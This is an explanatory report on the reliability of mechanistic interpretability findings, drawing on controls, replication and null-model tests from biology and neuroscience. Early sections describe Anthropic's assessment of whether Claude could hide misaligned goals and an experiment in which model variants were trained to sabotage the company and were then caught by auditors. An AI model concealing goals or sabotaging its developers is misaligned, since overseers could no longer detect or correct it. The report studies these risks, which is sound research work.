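# Can AI labs' interpretability findings be trusted without laboratory experiments or independent replication?

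## What interpretability researchers claim, and how biologists test claims of the same kind

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, so even they usually cannot explain how a network arrives at an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes the aim as using knowledge of those mechanisms to predict a network's behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or for other practical goals such as controlling it.

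AI companies now use findings of this kind in arguments about safety. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals at odds with what its developers intended) from the company's assessment. Part of the evidence was several person-weeks of open-ended work by interpretability researchers. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught coherent misaligned goals active across many contexts, but did not expect it to catch misalignment confined to contexts the researchers had not studied. In the system card (the technical document published with a model) for the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

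Companies have also used interpretability to make claims about biology. The firm Prima Mente trained a network called Pleiades on the human epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied how Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood, and proposed a new class of biomarkers based on the lengths of DNA fragments. Goodfire's technical write-up calls this idea an "interpretability-derived hypothesis", while its product page, *Life Sciences*, calls the same work the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks.

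Some interpretability researchers worry that their field treats hypotheses as findings. Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, wrote that conflating hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in interpretability. Knowing what researchers measure helps clarify what it would take to establish a hypothesis as a finding.

### How a network turns an input into an output

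A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the calculation and nudges the weights to bring the output closer to the desired one. The weights stay fixed after training. Nobody writes down the strategies the network learns, and *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic blog post for general readers, calls them inscrutable to the model's developers.

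Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, so the numbers at the position of "is" can depend on "France". Other layers, called MLPs, process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token it could output next, and "Paris" should have the highest probability.

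The numbers that the network computes as it processes its input are its activations. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. Networks for biology work in much the same way, but the input might be a stretch of DNA or a protein sequence, and the output might be a missing letter or a diagnosis.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Researchers usually can't find a concept such as "France" in a single unit, or neuron, of the network, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. A feature is a direction (a pattern across neurons) or a single unit that researchers take to stand for one concept.

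The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network. Call the activations at one layer and position *h*. The SAE converts *h* into a longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it as *b* + *Dz*. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, each entry of *z* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training objective, which is to make the average of this quantity small:

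‖*h* − *b* − *Dz*‖² + λΩ(*z*)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, Ω(*z*), penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The formula does not reward finding the units the original network computes with. Researchers hope that sparse features are those units, but they have to check this separately.

Suppose an SAE yields a feature that is active on sentences about French cooking, French elections and the Loire. A researcher reads the sentences and writes the label "France". Several tools can now test that label:

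- A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given piece of information from activations, here whether a prompt concerns France. A good score shows that the information is present. It does not show that the network uses it, and Sharkey and colleagues list this as one of the two main problems with probing.
- Steering raises or lowers the feature artificially. If raising "France" on the prompt "My favourite city is" makes "Paris" more likely, the feature has some influence on the output.
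- Ablation removes or zeroes the feature while the network processes the original prompt. If the probability of "Paris" collapses, the answer depended on it.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher takes activations from "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output flips from "Paris" to "Rome", the patched component carries something that separates the two countries. The experiment is silent about whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

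A circuit is a small part of a network proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. For the capital question, it might be a "France" feature and a "capital" feature that together activate a "say Paris" feature. Researchers sometimes draw a proposed circuit as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a two-step version of the capital question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

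These tools support claims of quite different strength. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can predict a property, or be useful for steering it, without being part of how the unmodified network handles that property. A "France" feature could pass both the probe and the steering test even if the network normally produces "Paris" without using it.

### How a biologist shows that a gene does something

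Interpretability researchers themselves compare their work to biology. Joshua Batson of Anthropic told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that Futurism relayed, that the work is "very much a biological type of analysis". Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope and their features to cells, but caution against taking the cell comparison too literally, because a cell is well defined and a feature is still fuzzy. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, liken the search for features to the cataloguing of finch beaks that inspired the theory of evolution. They say that observation comes first and supplies a hypothesis, which targeted experiments must then validate.

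Biologists have a standard routine for those targeted experiments. Suppose a biologist knows that baker's yeast can live on a sugar called galactose and suspects, correctly, that it needs a gene named GAL1 to do so. GAL1 encodes the enzyme for the first chemical step in using the sugar. The biologist deletes the gene, which is called a knockout, and finds that the altered yeast forms no colonies on a plate where galactose is the only sugar.

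This result alone proves little. The plate might be bad, so biologists also put unaltered yeast on an identical plate as a positive control, a case where the effect should appear. The deletion might have made the cells generally sick, so they also put the altered yeast on ordinary glucose, where it should thrive. Finally, they put unaltered yeast on a plate with no sugar as a negative control, a case where the effect should be absent. If colonies form there, the plates contain some other food, and growth on them doesn't show that the yeast can use the sugar being tested.

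The biologist then does a rescue experiment, putting a working copy of GAL1 into some of the knockout cells on a small ring of DNA and giving other knockout cells the same ring without the gene. If only the cells with the gene recover, the cause was the missing gene rather than accidental damage during the deletion. Rescue is often described as a test of sufficiency, but the gene is sufficient only in combination with everything else in a yeast cell. Living on galactose takes several enzymes, so adding GAL1 to a cell that lacks the others would achieve nothing.

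Further tests make other explanations less likely. The biologist can put the gene under an adjustable switch and look for a dose response, meaning that growth rises with the amount of enzyme until something else limits it. The biologist can also break the cells open and measure the chemical reaction directly. Both this assay and the growth assay can mislead, but rarely for the same reason. Whoever counts the colonies should not know which plate is which, a precaution called blinding. Finally, another laboratory repeats the work with its own yeast, plates and staff.

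### The same tests in a network

Nearly every step in that routine has a counterpart in interpretability.

| Test in yeast | What it establishes | Nearest experiment in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | The method can detect a real effect | Run the method on a network with a known mechanism |
| Negative control | The method stays quiet when there is nothing to find | Run it on a network with random weights, or make an edit that should change nothing |
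| Knockout | The gene is necessary | Ablation |
| Rescue or added expression | The gene is sufficient, in context | Activation patching, steering |
| Dose response | The effect tracks the amount | Steering at several strengths |
| Second assay | The result does not depend on one technique | A method that rests on different assumptions |
| Blinding | Expectations did not colour the scoring | Predictions from the label alone, on unseen inputs |
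| Another laboratory | The result does not depend on one team | Outsiders rebuild the experiment |

Interpretability researchers have more control over their experiments than yeast geneticists do. They can run the same input twice and get the same activations, access any unit in the network, and undo every intervention. This control also makes the experiments cheap. But the results are hard to interpret, because each method only partly matches the biological method it is paired with.

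A network with random weights is the standard null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. It is a less clean control than a plate without sugar, because the input has structure of its own and some of that structure passes through even an untrained network. This may help explain why random and trained networks received similar interpretability scores in several tests that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss.

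A different negative control sits closer to the empty ring of DNA. The researcher passes the activations through the SAE, alters no feature, and puts the reconstruction back into the network. Any change in behaviour is damage from the tool. The damage can be large: Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its text prediction as poor as that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An experimenter who edits the "France" feature this way and sees "Paris" disappear cannot tell the edit from the damage. The remedy is to keep the reconstruction error in place and add only the difference that the edit makes:

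*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z*′ is the edited list of features. If the edit changes nothing, *h*′ equals *h* and the network runs as before. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend control edits of matched size, to show whether any edit of that size would have had the same effect.

For positive controls, researchers can write the weights of a small network by hand, or compile a simple program into them, and check whether an interpretability method recovers the mechanism they put there. Success on a small network is only limited evidence that the method works on a production model. In a more realistic test, described in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two benign models, so the experiment had both positive and negative controls.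 But the researchers had not explicitly trained the three variants to conceal what they were doing. The experiment also tested the audit as a whole, so it gives little indication of how much the interpretability work in the Opus 4.6 assessment would have caught alone.

Ablating a feature differs from knocking out a gene. A gene has a start and an end in the DNA sequence, whereas a feature's boundaries depend on the SAE that produced it. One concept may be split across several features, or a specialised feature may represent part of what a broader one would otherwise cover, so a "France" feature can be zero while information about France is still present. *Position* (2026) lists several hidden assumptions in causal claims about networks, including that ablation removes everything the network represents about the concept. Redundancy can also make ablation misleading. If two pathways lead to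 "Paris", removing one may change nothing, even though the network was using it. Biologists have the same problem with duplicate genes, where a cell can lose one copy and still function.

The opposite error can happen when zeroing a feature pushes the network into a state that no natural input would produce, and the answer fails for reasons that have nothing to do with France. This is the sick-yeast problem, and the equivalent of the glucose plate is checking that unrelated prompts still get sensible answers.

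Patching most resembles a rescue experiment when the researcher starts from a run that gives the wrong answer, copies in one component from a run that gives the right one, and sees the right answer return. The same caution about sufficiency applies here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes patching, ablation and steering as tests of whether a variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a specified distribution of inputs. A component that restores "Paris" on one template may have no effect when the question is worded differently.

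Patching can also look like a successful rescue while identifying the wrong mechanism, a problem that Lamsiyah and colleagues take from work by Makelov and others. A direction may combine one part that tracks the country but doesn't affect the output with another that strongly affects the output but is normally dormant. Patching along that direction lets the first part's signal activate the second, so the answer changes through a route that the network never used before the experiment. Biologists run a similar risk when they force a gene's expression far above its normal level and see effects that the gene never has in a healthy cell.

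Dose responses are easy to collect, since a researcher can steer at twenty strengths in an afternoon. But the field has no common unit of strength. The scale of a feature's activity depends on how the SAE's builder normalised the columns of *D*, so a strength of 5 in one study may correspond to 50 in another. A curve within one study is still much more informative than a single strength that researchers picked because it worked.

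Second assays deserve more suspicion in interpretability than in biology, because two methods for studying a network often share parts. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, drew attribution graphs from a simplified replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then checked them by intervening in Haiku itself. Because of how they applied the interventions, some of the effects were bound to match the graph, and they call validation in those cases trivial. They rightly put most weight on changes in the model's actual output. Methods that are more independent can disagree outright. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that one line of research found language models representing numbers on a helix and adding them by trigonometry, while attribution graphs of the same task show something more like a lookup table. They suspect that their own tool breaks up the geometry. The disagreement is like getting different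 results from a growth plate and a chemical test in yeast, and its cause still has to be found.

Interpretability researchers rarely use blinding. Lindsey and colleagues did fix their feature labels before measuring the effects of interventions, which removed the temptation to fit the labels to the results. They also judged that their method had revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but called this judgment subjective because they had neither preregistered hypotheses nor run a blinded comparison. Partial blinding would take little effort. A person or program that has seen only the label "France" can predict whether new sentences will activate the feature, including sentences about related places such as Belgium or Quebec.

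### Repeating a result, and leaving the computer

In this report, reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data, model and code. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data, a new model or a new implementation. Some fields swap the two terms.

The distinction between reproducing a result and replicating it matters less in biology, because a second laboratory always grows new cells and so replicates to some degree even when it only intends to reproduce. A neural network, however, can be copied perfectly. Reproducing a result on the copy will expose a bug or a misreported number, but any quirk of that network will also reappear. In this sense, a study of a single network has a sample size of one, however many prompts it uses.

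Commercial models add another obstacle, because outsiders cannot reproduce experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku without access to its activations. They can still test the approach on other models, and several groups have rebuilt Anthropic's circuit-tracing method for small open ones. Sharkey and colleagues want the field to adopt shared test subjects, as biologists did with the fruit fly and the bacterium *E. coli*. Their ideal network would be open and require little compute, with public training data and several versions trained from different random starting points. Researchers could compare those versions to test whether a circuit comes from the task or from one training run. At the time of the review by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers had mostly worked on networks that met only some of these criteria, such as GPT-2.

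Every network experiment described so far takes place in silico, meaning by computation alone. This does not limit tests of claims about a network, because the network is itself a computation and the researcher is experimenting on it directly. But ablation and patching inside Pleiades cannot show what happens in a patient's blood, so a claim about Alzheimer's disease may at some point need wet-lab validation, which means testing a prediction by experiment on cells, molecules, tissue or organisms. Prima Mente operates a wet lab for this purpose. Goodfire describes its own part in the collaboration as in silico. By its account, Prima Mente's model could have been relying on a huge number of signals, and Prima Mente needed a shorter list before it could validate specific biomarkers by experiment.

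## Deciding whether a claim is about the model or about the living world

Prima Mente needs a wet lab to follow up its work on Alzheimer's disease because its claims are about the disease, whereas Anthropic can study Claude without one because its claims are about the model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a model audit, which examines how a model behaves, from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about whatever it models. The paper argues that interpretability research often conflates the two, and that scientists often imply that a pattern they found in a model also holds in the world.

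A single sentence can make claims about both the model and the living world. For example, "The network discovered that this protein opens DNA" makes one claim about what the network learned and another about what the protein does in cells. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and testing them requires different experiments.

### Five claims and the evidence each one needs

The protein Sox2, for example, attaches to DNA at a short pattern of letters, its motif, and can help open tightly packed DNA. Cells keep much of their DNA packed this way, and most of the machinery that reads genes can reach only open stretches. In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, researchers trained a network called ChromBPNet to predict from DNA sequence which stretches are open in mouse embryonic stem cells. They then scored how much each letter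 contributed to the predictions and grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs.

Someone who reads about such a network and concludes that "Sox2 opens DNA" could be making any of five claims. The mechanism in this table is an invented example.

| Claim | Version for Sox2 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The network's activations carry information about whether a sequence contains the Sox2 motif | A probe reads the motif from the trained network better than from a random one |
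| Use | The network's predictions depend on the motif | Predicted openness falls when researchers scramble the motif or ablate the feature that tracks it, and control edits of the same size do much less |
| Mechanism | The network detects the motif, then raises its prediction further if an Oct4 motif lies nearby | Interventions for which this account and its rivals predict different results |
| Generality | Other networks do the same | The same tests on networks with different starting weights, designs or training data |
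| World | In living cells, Sox2 opens the DNA around its motif | Researchers remove Sox2 from cells, or alter its motif, and measure which DNA is open |

Presence is a very weak claim here, because the motif is part of the input.

Claims about language models most often go beyond their evidence when they move from saying that information is present in a model to saying that the model uses it, and then to describing a mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request, as an example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the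 tested conditions. They still can't call it *the* refusal mechanism or assume that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

Joshi and colleagues also ask, more specifically, what change to the activations would have produced a refusal for a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer holds for that prompt, but extending it to others requires a model of how the parts of the network interact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem as a mismatch between the quantity researchers measured and the one their claim is about.

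Testing whether a finding holds beyond one network requires a second network, and the stem-cell researchers trained one. This second network, BPNet, learned from a different measurement, a map of where Sox2 and four other proteins attach to DNA. Both networks trained on the same 154,827 stretches of DNA so that both could learn the same motifs. According to an earlier version of the study, *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, the networks recovered the expected motif for each protein, except that the network trained on DNA openness did not find the motif for Nanog.

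The two networks' agreement on Sox2 is more informative than agreement between two copies of one network, because their training data came from two kinds of experiment. But both experiments used the same line of mouse cells, so a peculiarity of that line could show up in both networks. The disagreement on Nanog is harder to interpret, because Nanog may attach to DNA without doing much to open it, or the openness network may have missed a real effect. Removing Nanog from cells and measuring DNA openness would help to distinguish these explanations, but further comparison of the two networks probably would not.

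The mechanism claim implies the use claim, because a network cannot compute something with a motif it ignores. But the generality claim is about networks and the claim about the living world is about cells, and neither implies the other. Sox2 could open DNA even if no network had learned its motif, and every network could rely on a motif that does nothing in a cell.

### Claims about a network

Suppose an experiment on stem cells showed that Sox2 opens no DNA at all. ChromBPNet would be a worse guide to biology than its builders hoped, but its predictions would still depend on the Sox2 motif. Anyone with the network could confirm this by scrambling the motif and running the network again. That run directly tests the claim about the network, and no wet-lab result could refute it. The same goes for claims about how Claude adds numbers or refuses requests, so a fair objection to them would name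 a test on the network that nobody has done, rather than the lack of laboratory validation.

Being able to run any experiment on a system doesn't guarantee finding the right explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. In one experiment, they simulated the chip running three video games, disabled its transistors one at a time, and found some whose loss stopped only one game. Each of these transistors does a small generic job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them were specifically for *Donkey Kong*. The methods found real structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

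Interpretability researchers are in much the same position. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that they can find several incompatible explanations that fit a network equally well, despite their access to it.

This is a good reason to doubt claims about mechanism, but the remedy is a better experiment on the network. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up won't distinguish them, however carefully it is done, but holding a magnet near them will. For the chip, the equivalent might be to feed a suspected adder different pairs of numbers and check its output. A wet lab can't provide a comparable test, because the claim doesn't involve cells or tissue.

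### Claims about organisms

Claims about organisms, by contrast, need evidence from outside the model, because a model can be fully understood and still be wrong. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out that Newton's law of gravity is equally easy to interpret whether its constant has the measured value or is 1.0. Someone who understood the formula perfectly could not tell from it which version describes the planets. They reserve "explainability" for connecting a model to knowledge of its subject, which they say "requires inputs beyond the model's mechanistic structure".

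A model can be accurate on its data even when the data misrepresent the world, as happened in cancer research. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that 32 of 33 types of cancer carry a distinctive mix of microbes. They had analysed 17,625 samples from a large public archive, and most of their machine-learning models were 95 to 100% accurate at tasks such as telling one cancer from the others. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-examined the underlying DNA sequences in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found two errors.

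The first error was to count human DNA as bacterial. Nearly all the DNA in a tumour sample is human, and the original team's filter left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked. The team then matched the fragments against a database of microbial genomes, many of them unfinished drafts containing stretches of mislabelled human DNA. The database did not include the human genome, so leftover human fragments were matched to bacteria. In bladder cancer, the original study counted an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

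The second error created the signal that the models learned. The team had adjusted the counts to remove differences between batches of samples, but the adjustment accidentally gave some cancers their own distinctive values. For example, only one of the 17,625 samples contained any trace of *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of shrimp viruses, and it had just two fragments. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the value 3.078874655 for this virus, while only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A model could pick out the cancer almost perfectly with a single cut-off, and *Hepandensovirus* became the most heavily weighted feature in one of the models for that cancer.

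If an interpretability team had studied a network trained on those adjusted numbers, a probe would have found the virus value in the activations. Ablating that value would probably have hurt the network's accuracy, and other networks trained on the same numbers would have learned to use it too. The findings could have passed tests of presence, use, mechanism and generality. The claim that these tumours contain the virus would still have been false, and each further test on the networks would have made it look better supported.

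Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because many of the models relied on microbes that made no sense in human disease, including ocean-dwelling species and others known only from extreme environments. A list of the inputs a model relies on can therefore expose bad data if an expert in the subject reads it.

The original researchers defended the cancer-specific signals in a 2024 reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed to validation in an independent, heavily decontaminated set of samples and to later papers from other laboratories. *Nature* retracted their 2020 paper later that year. Support from other groups is much stronger evidence if they collected their own samples than if they reused the disputed data. Gihawi and colleagues judged more than a dozen follow-up studies likely to be invalid because they had reused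 it.

Even accurate data can fit several accounts of what causes what. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) gives the example of miasma, the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up filth often improved people's health, so even an intervention seemed to support the theory. Germ theory became compelling only when new evidence separated the smells from exposure to particular microbes, which more records of smells and deaths would not have done. Gregor Mendel, by contrast, could infer hereditary factors he never saw, because he chose simple traits and controlled which plants he crossed.

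Researchers can still learn something about the world by analysing a model when the question is modest and the data are sound. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with school grades in Portugal. A simple linear model predicts that each extra point in Portuguese, on a 20-point scale, goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). A neural network that uses every recorded attribute of the students cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights don't correspond to anything about the students. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that researchers can instead analyse the network as a whole, for instance by tracing how its predicted mathematics grade changes with the Portuguese grade, and can quantify the uncertainty of the result.

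That answer is an association, so it doesn't show whether better Portuguese lessons would raise anyone's mathematics grade. "Sox2 opens DNA" is a causal claim, so it needs evidence from an intervention in cells. The claim that a blood test can detect Alzheimer's disease requires less, since a biomarker can be useful without causing the disease, but the association has to hold in new patients.

### When existing data can replace a new experiment

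Gihawi and colleagues overturned a biological claim without doing laboratory experiments. They used archived evidence from outside the models and from before the faulty processing. This suggests that "wet-lab validation" is sometimes the wrong thing to ask for.

Jafari, Guan and colleagues go further in *Re-evaluating experimental validation in the Big Data Era* (2021). They want biologists to replace the phrase "experimental validation" with "corroboration", because "validation" implies that a small bench experiment outranks a large computational analysis, and they think that ranking is often backwards. One of their examples is counting the copies of a chromosome region in a tumour. The traditional standard is to look at perhaps 20 to 100 cells under a microscope, using one or a few fluorescent probes, and judge by eye which spots are real. Whole-genome sequencing uses signals from thousands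 of positions in the region and applies a statistical threshold. Similarly, a western blot detects a protein with an antibody that may recognise less than 1% of it, while mass spectrometry may identify fragments covering about 30%.

They are persuasive on these cases, but each case is about detecting whether a tumour has an extra copy of a DNA region or whether a protein is present. In each, the large dataset came from laboratory measurements. Claims about what a gene or protein does are different, because a larger catalogue of cells that haven't been experimentally altered may only show the same correlations in more detail.

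Existing data can support a causal claim if somebody has already done the relevant intervention. The main example is large CRISPR screens, in which laboratories disable thousands of genes and record the effects. A screen can replace new bench work if it includes the right intervention in a suitable type of cell and the network was not trained on its results. For Sox2, data from stem cells that had lost the protein would be enough. Often no such data exist for a newly proposed motif, and then somebody has to do the experiment.

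### How often wet-lab findings hold up

Wet-lab results also have an uneven record. Over about a decade, scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to confirm published findings before building research programmes on them. In *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (2012), Begley and Ellis reported that Amgen had confirmed the findings of only 6 of 53 "landmark" papers (11%). When the scientists couldn't reproduce a finding, they tried to contact the original researchers, exchange materials and repeat the experiments under those researchers' direction, occasionally in the original laboratory. A team at Bayer had reported a confirmation rate of about 25% the year before.

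The Amgen figure probably overstates how unreliable ordinary cancer biology was. The firm deliberately chose papers that described something completely new, and it expected some to fail. It also tested the findings in additional experimental models, a tougher standard than repeating the original experiment. Outsiders can't check much of this because the companies released very little about which studies failed or how they repeated them.

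The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was much more open. It chose 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012 and set out to repeat 193 of their experiments, and reviewers had to approve each plan before the laboratory work began. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the project completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were public for just 4 of the 193 experiments.

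Those 50 experiments covered 158 separate effects. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, judged success in several ways, and the choice of yardstick makes a large difference. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect:

- 79% of the replications found an effect in the same direction, though pure noise would manage 50%.
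- 43% found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. If the replications had been consistent with the originals, about 87% should have done so.
- The typical effect was far smaller. The median effect size in the replications was 85% below the median in the originals, as if a difference of 2 standard deviations had shrunk to 0.3.

The researchers could score 112 effects on all five of their main yes-or-no criteria, and 46% of those effects succeeded on at least three. The rate was 40% for positive effects and 80% for the much smaller group in which the original paper had reported no effect.

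These rates do not directly give the share of findings that are false, because a replication can also fail when the repeat goes wrong or the effect depends on unrecorded conditions. The project also completed only about a quarter of its planned experiments, and the rest might have turned out differently. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare this body of research to a diagnostic machine that selects ideas for clinical trials. They conclude that it currently selects many irreproducible findings, but that judging its performance also requires knowing how it handles the ideas it rejects.

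Results also fail to replicate in fields other than cancer research, though the rates vary. In *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, several laboratories ran the same three experiments, which measured four outcomes in total. Ten of the 12 replicates matched the overall result on statistical significance, but only 7 also matched it on effect size.

A single laboratory's experiment is useful but not conclusive. It tests the claim on living material, where the claim could have failed, and no test on a network does that. If researchers removed Sox2 from stem cells and the DNA around its motifs closed, they could no longer dismiss the motif as a quirk of the training data. But they might have used a contaminated batch of cells or published only the run that worked. Begley and Ellis found that researchers whose work had failed to replicate often presented a single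 experiment and did not routinely blind the people who analysed the data. The findings that Amgen confirmed came from researchers who had been careful about controls, materials and their own bias.

Replication is a separate demand from wet-lab testing because a second laboratory protects against many of these problems. It protects much less against a mistake that both laboratories share. Jafari and colleagues describe how early cancer studies identified the gene for titin, a giant muscle protein, as a driver of tumours because it was so often mutated. The gene has the longest coding sequence in the human genome, so it collects many mutations by chance. Studies of new groups of patients would very likely have kept appearing to confirm the finding. It disappeared when researchers adjusted for how often mutations arise by chance.

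## Checking whether the method also finds something in a random network

When interpretability researchers search thousands of features for one that matches a concept, chance can mislead them, as it misled the cancer researchers who studied titin. Interpretability researchers can measure this risk by running the same search on a network that has learned nothing.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

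In 2009 a group of psychologists put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They presented the results on a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009).

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers compared the signal while a photograph was on the screen with the signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries (p < 0.001). Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

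At a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests on pure noise give about eight false positives on average. Getting 16 isn't very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to come in clumps. For the same reason, counting only groups of adjacent voxels, as many researchers did at the time, gives little protection against false positives.

The proper remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. One kind of correction limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of getting even one false positive across all the tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 would become about 0.000006 for the salmon. Another kind limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Bennett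 and colleagues applied one correction of each kind, using a method better suited to brain scans than Bonferroni to limit the family-wise error rate. No active voxels remained, even when they relaxed both limits from 5% to 25%.

All the major brain-imaging software packages already offered corrections for multiple comparisons, but many researchers didn't use them. In the full paper that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies (74%) in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had.

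The same arithmetic applies to a sparse autoencoder. If a researcher tests 73,728 features, a normal number for a small language model, for correlation with some concept at p < 0.001, about 74 should pass by chance.

### Film reviews in an untrained language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, uses BERT, an early language model from Google, in place of the fish. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then searched these averages for information about whether each review was positive or negative. Several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

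The correlations may well be false positives, like those in the salmon study. The researchers tested many directions in every layer, and the correlations are only nominally significant, meaning significant before correction for multiple tests.

The probe probably succeeds because the words of the review enter the random network, whereas nothing about the photographs could reach the salmon's brain. Each word starts out as its own arbitrary list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without erasing them. A probe can therefore learn that the numbers for "awful" tend to go with bad reviews. Correcting for multiple comparisons wouldn't remove this result, because the information is there. But the result isn't evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment. For that, a probe on the trained network has to beat a probe on a random network, which is harder than beating chance.

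### Saliency maps that survive scrambled weights

Researchers were already making this kind of comparison for image classifiers in 2018. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to a classifier's prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back until no learned weights remained. They redrew the saliency maps at each stage. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture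 without using a trained network.

For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Maps made with a method called integrated gradients still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs in the map, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, no longer matched the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the difference.

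Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

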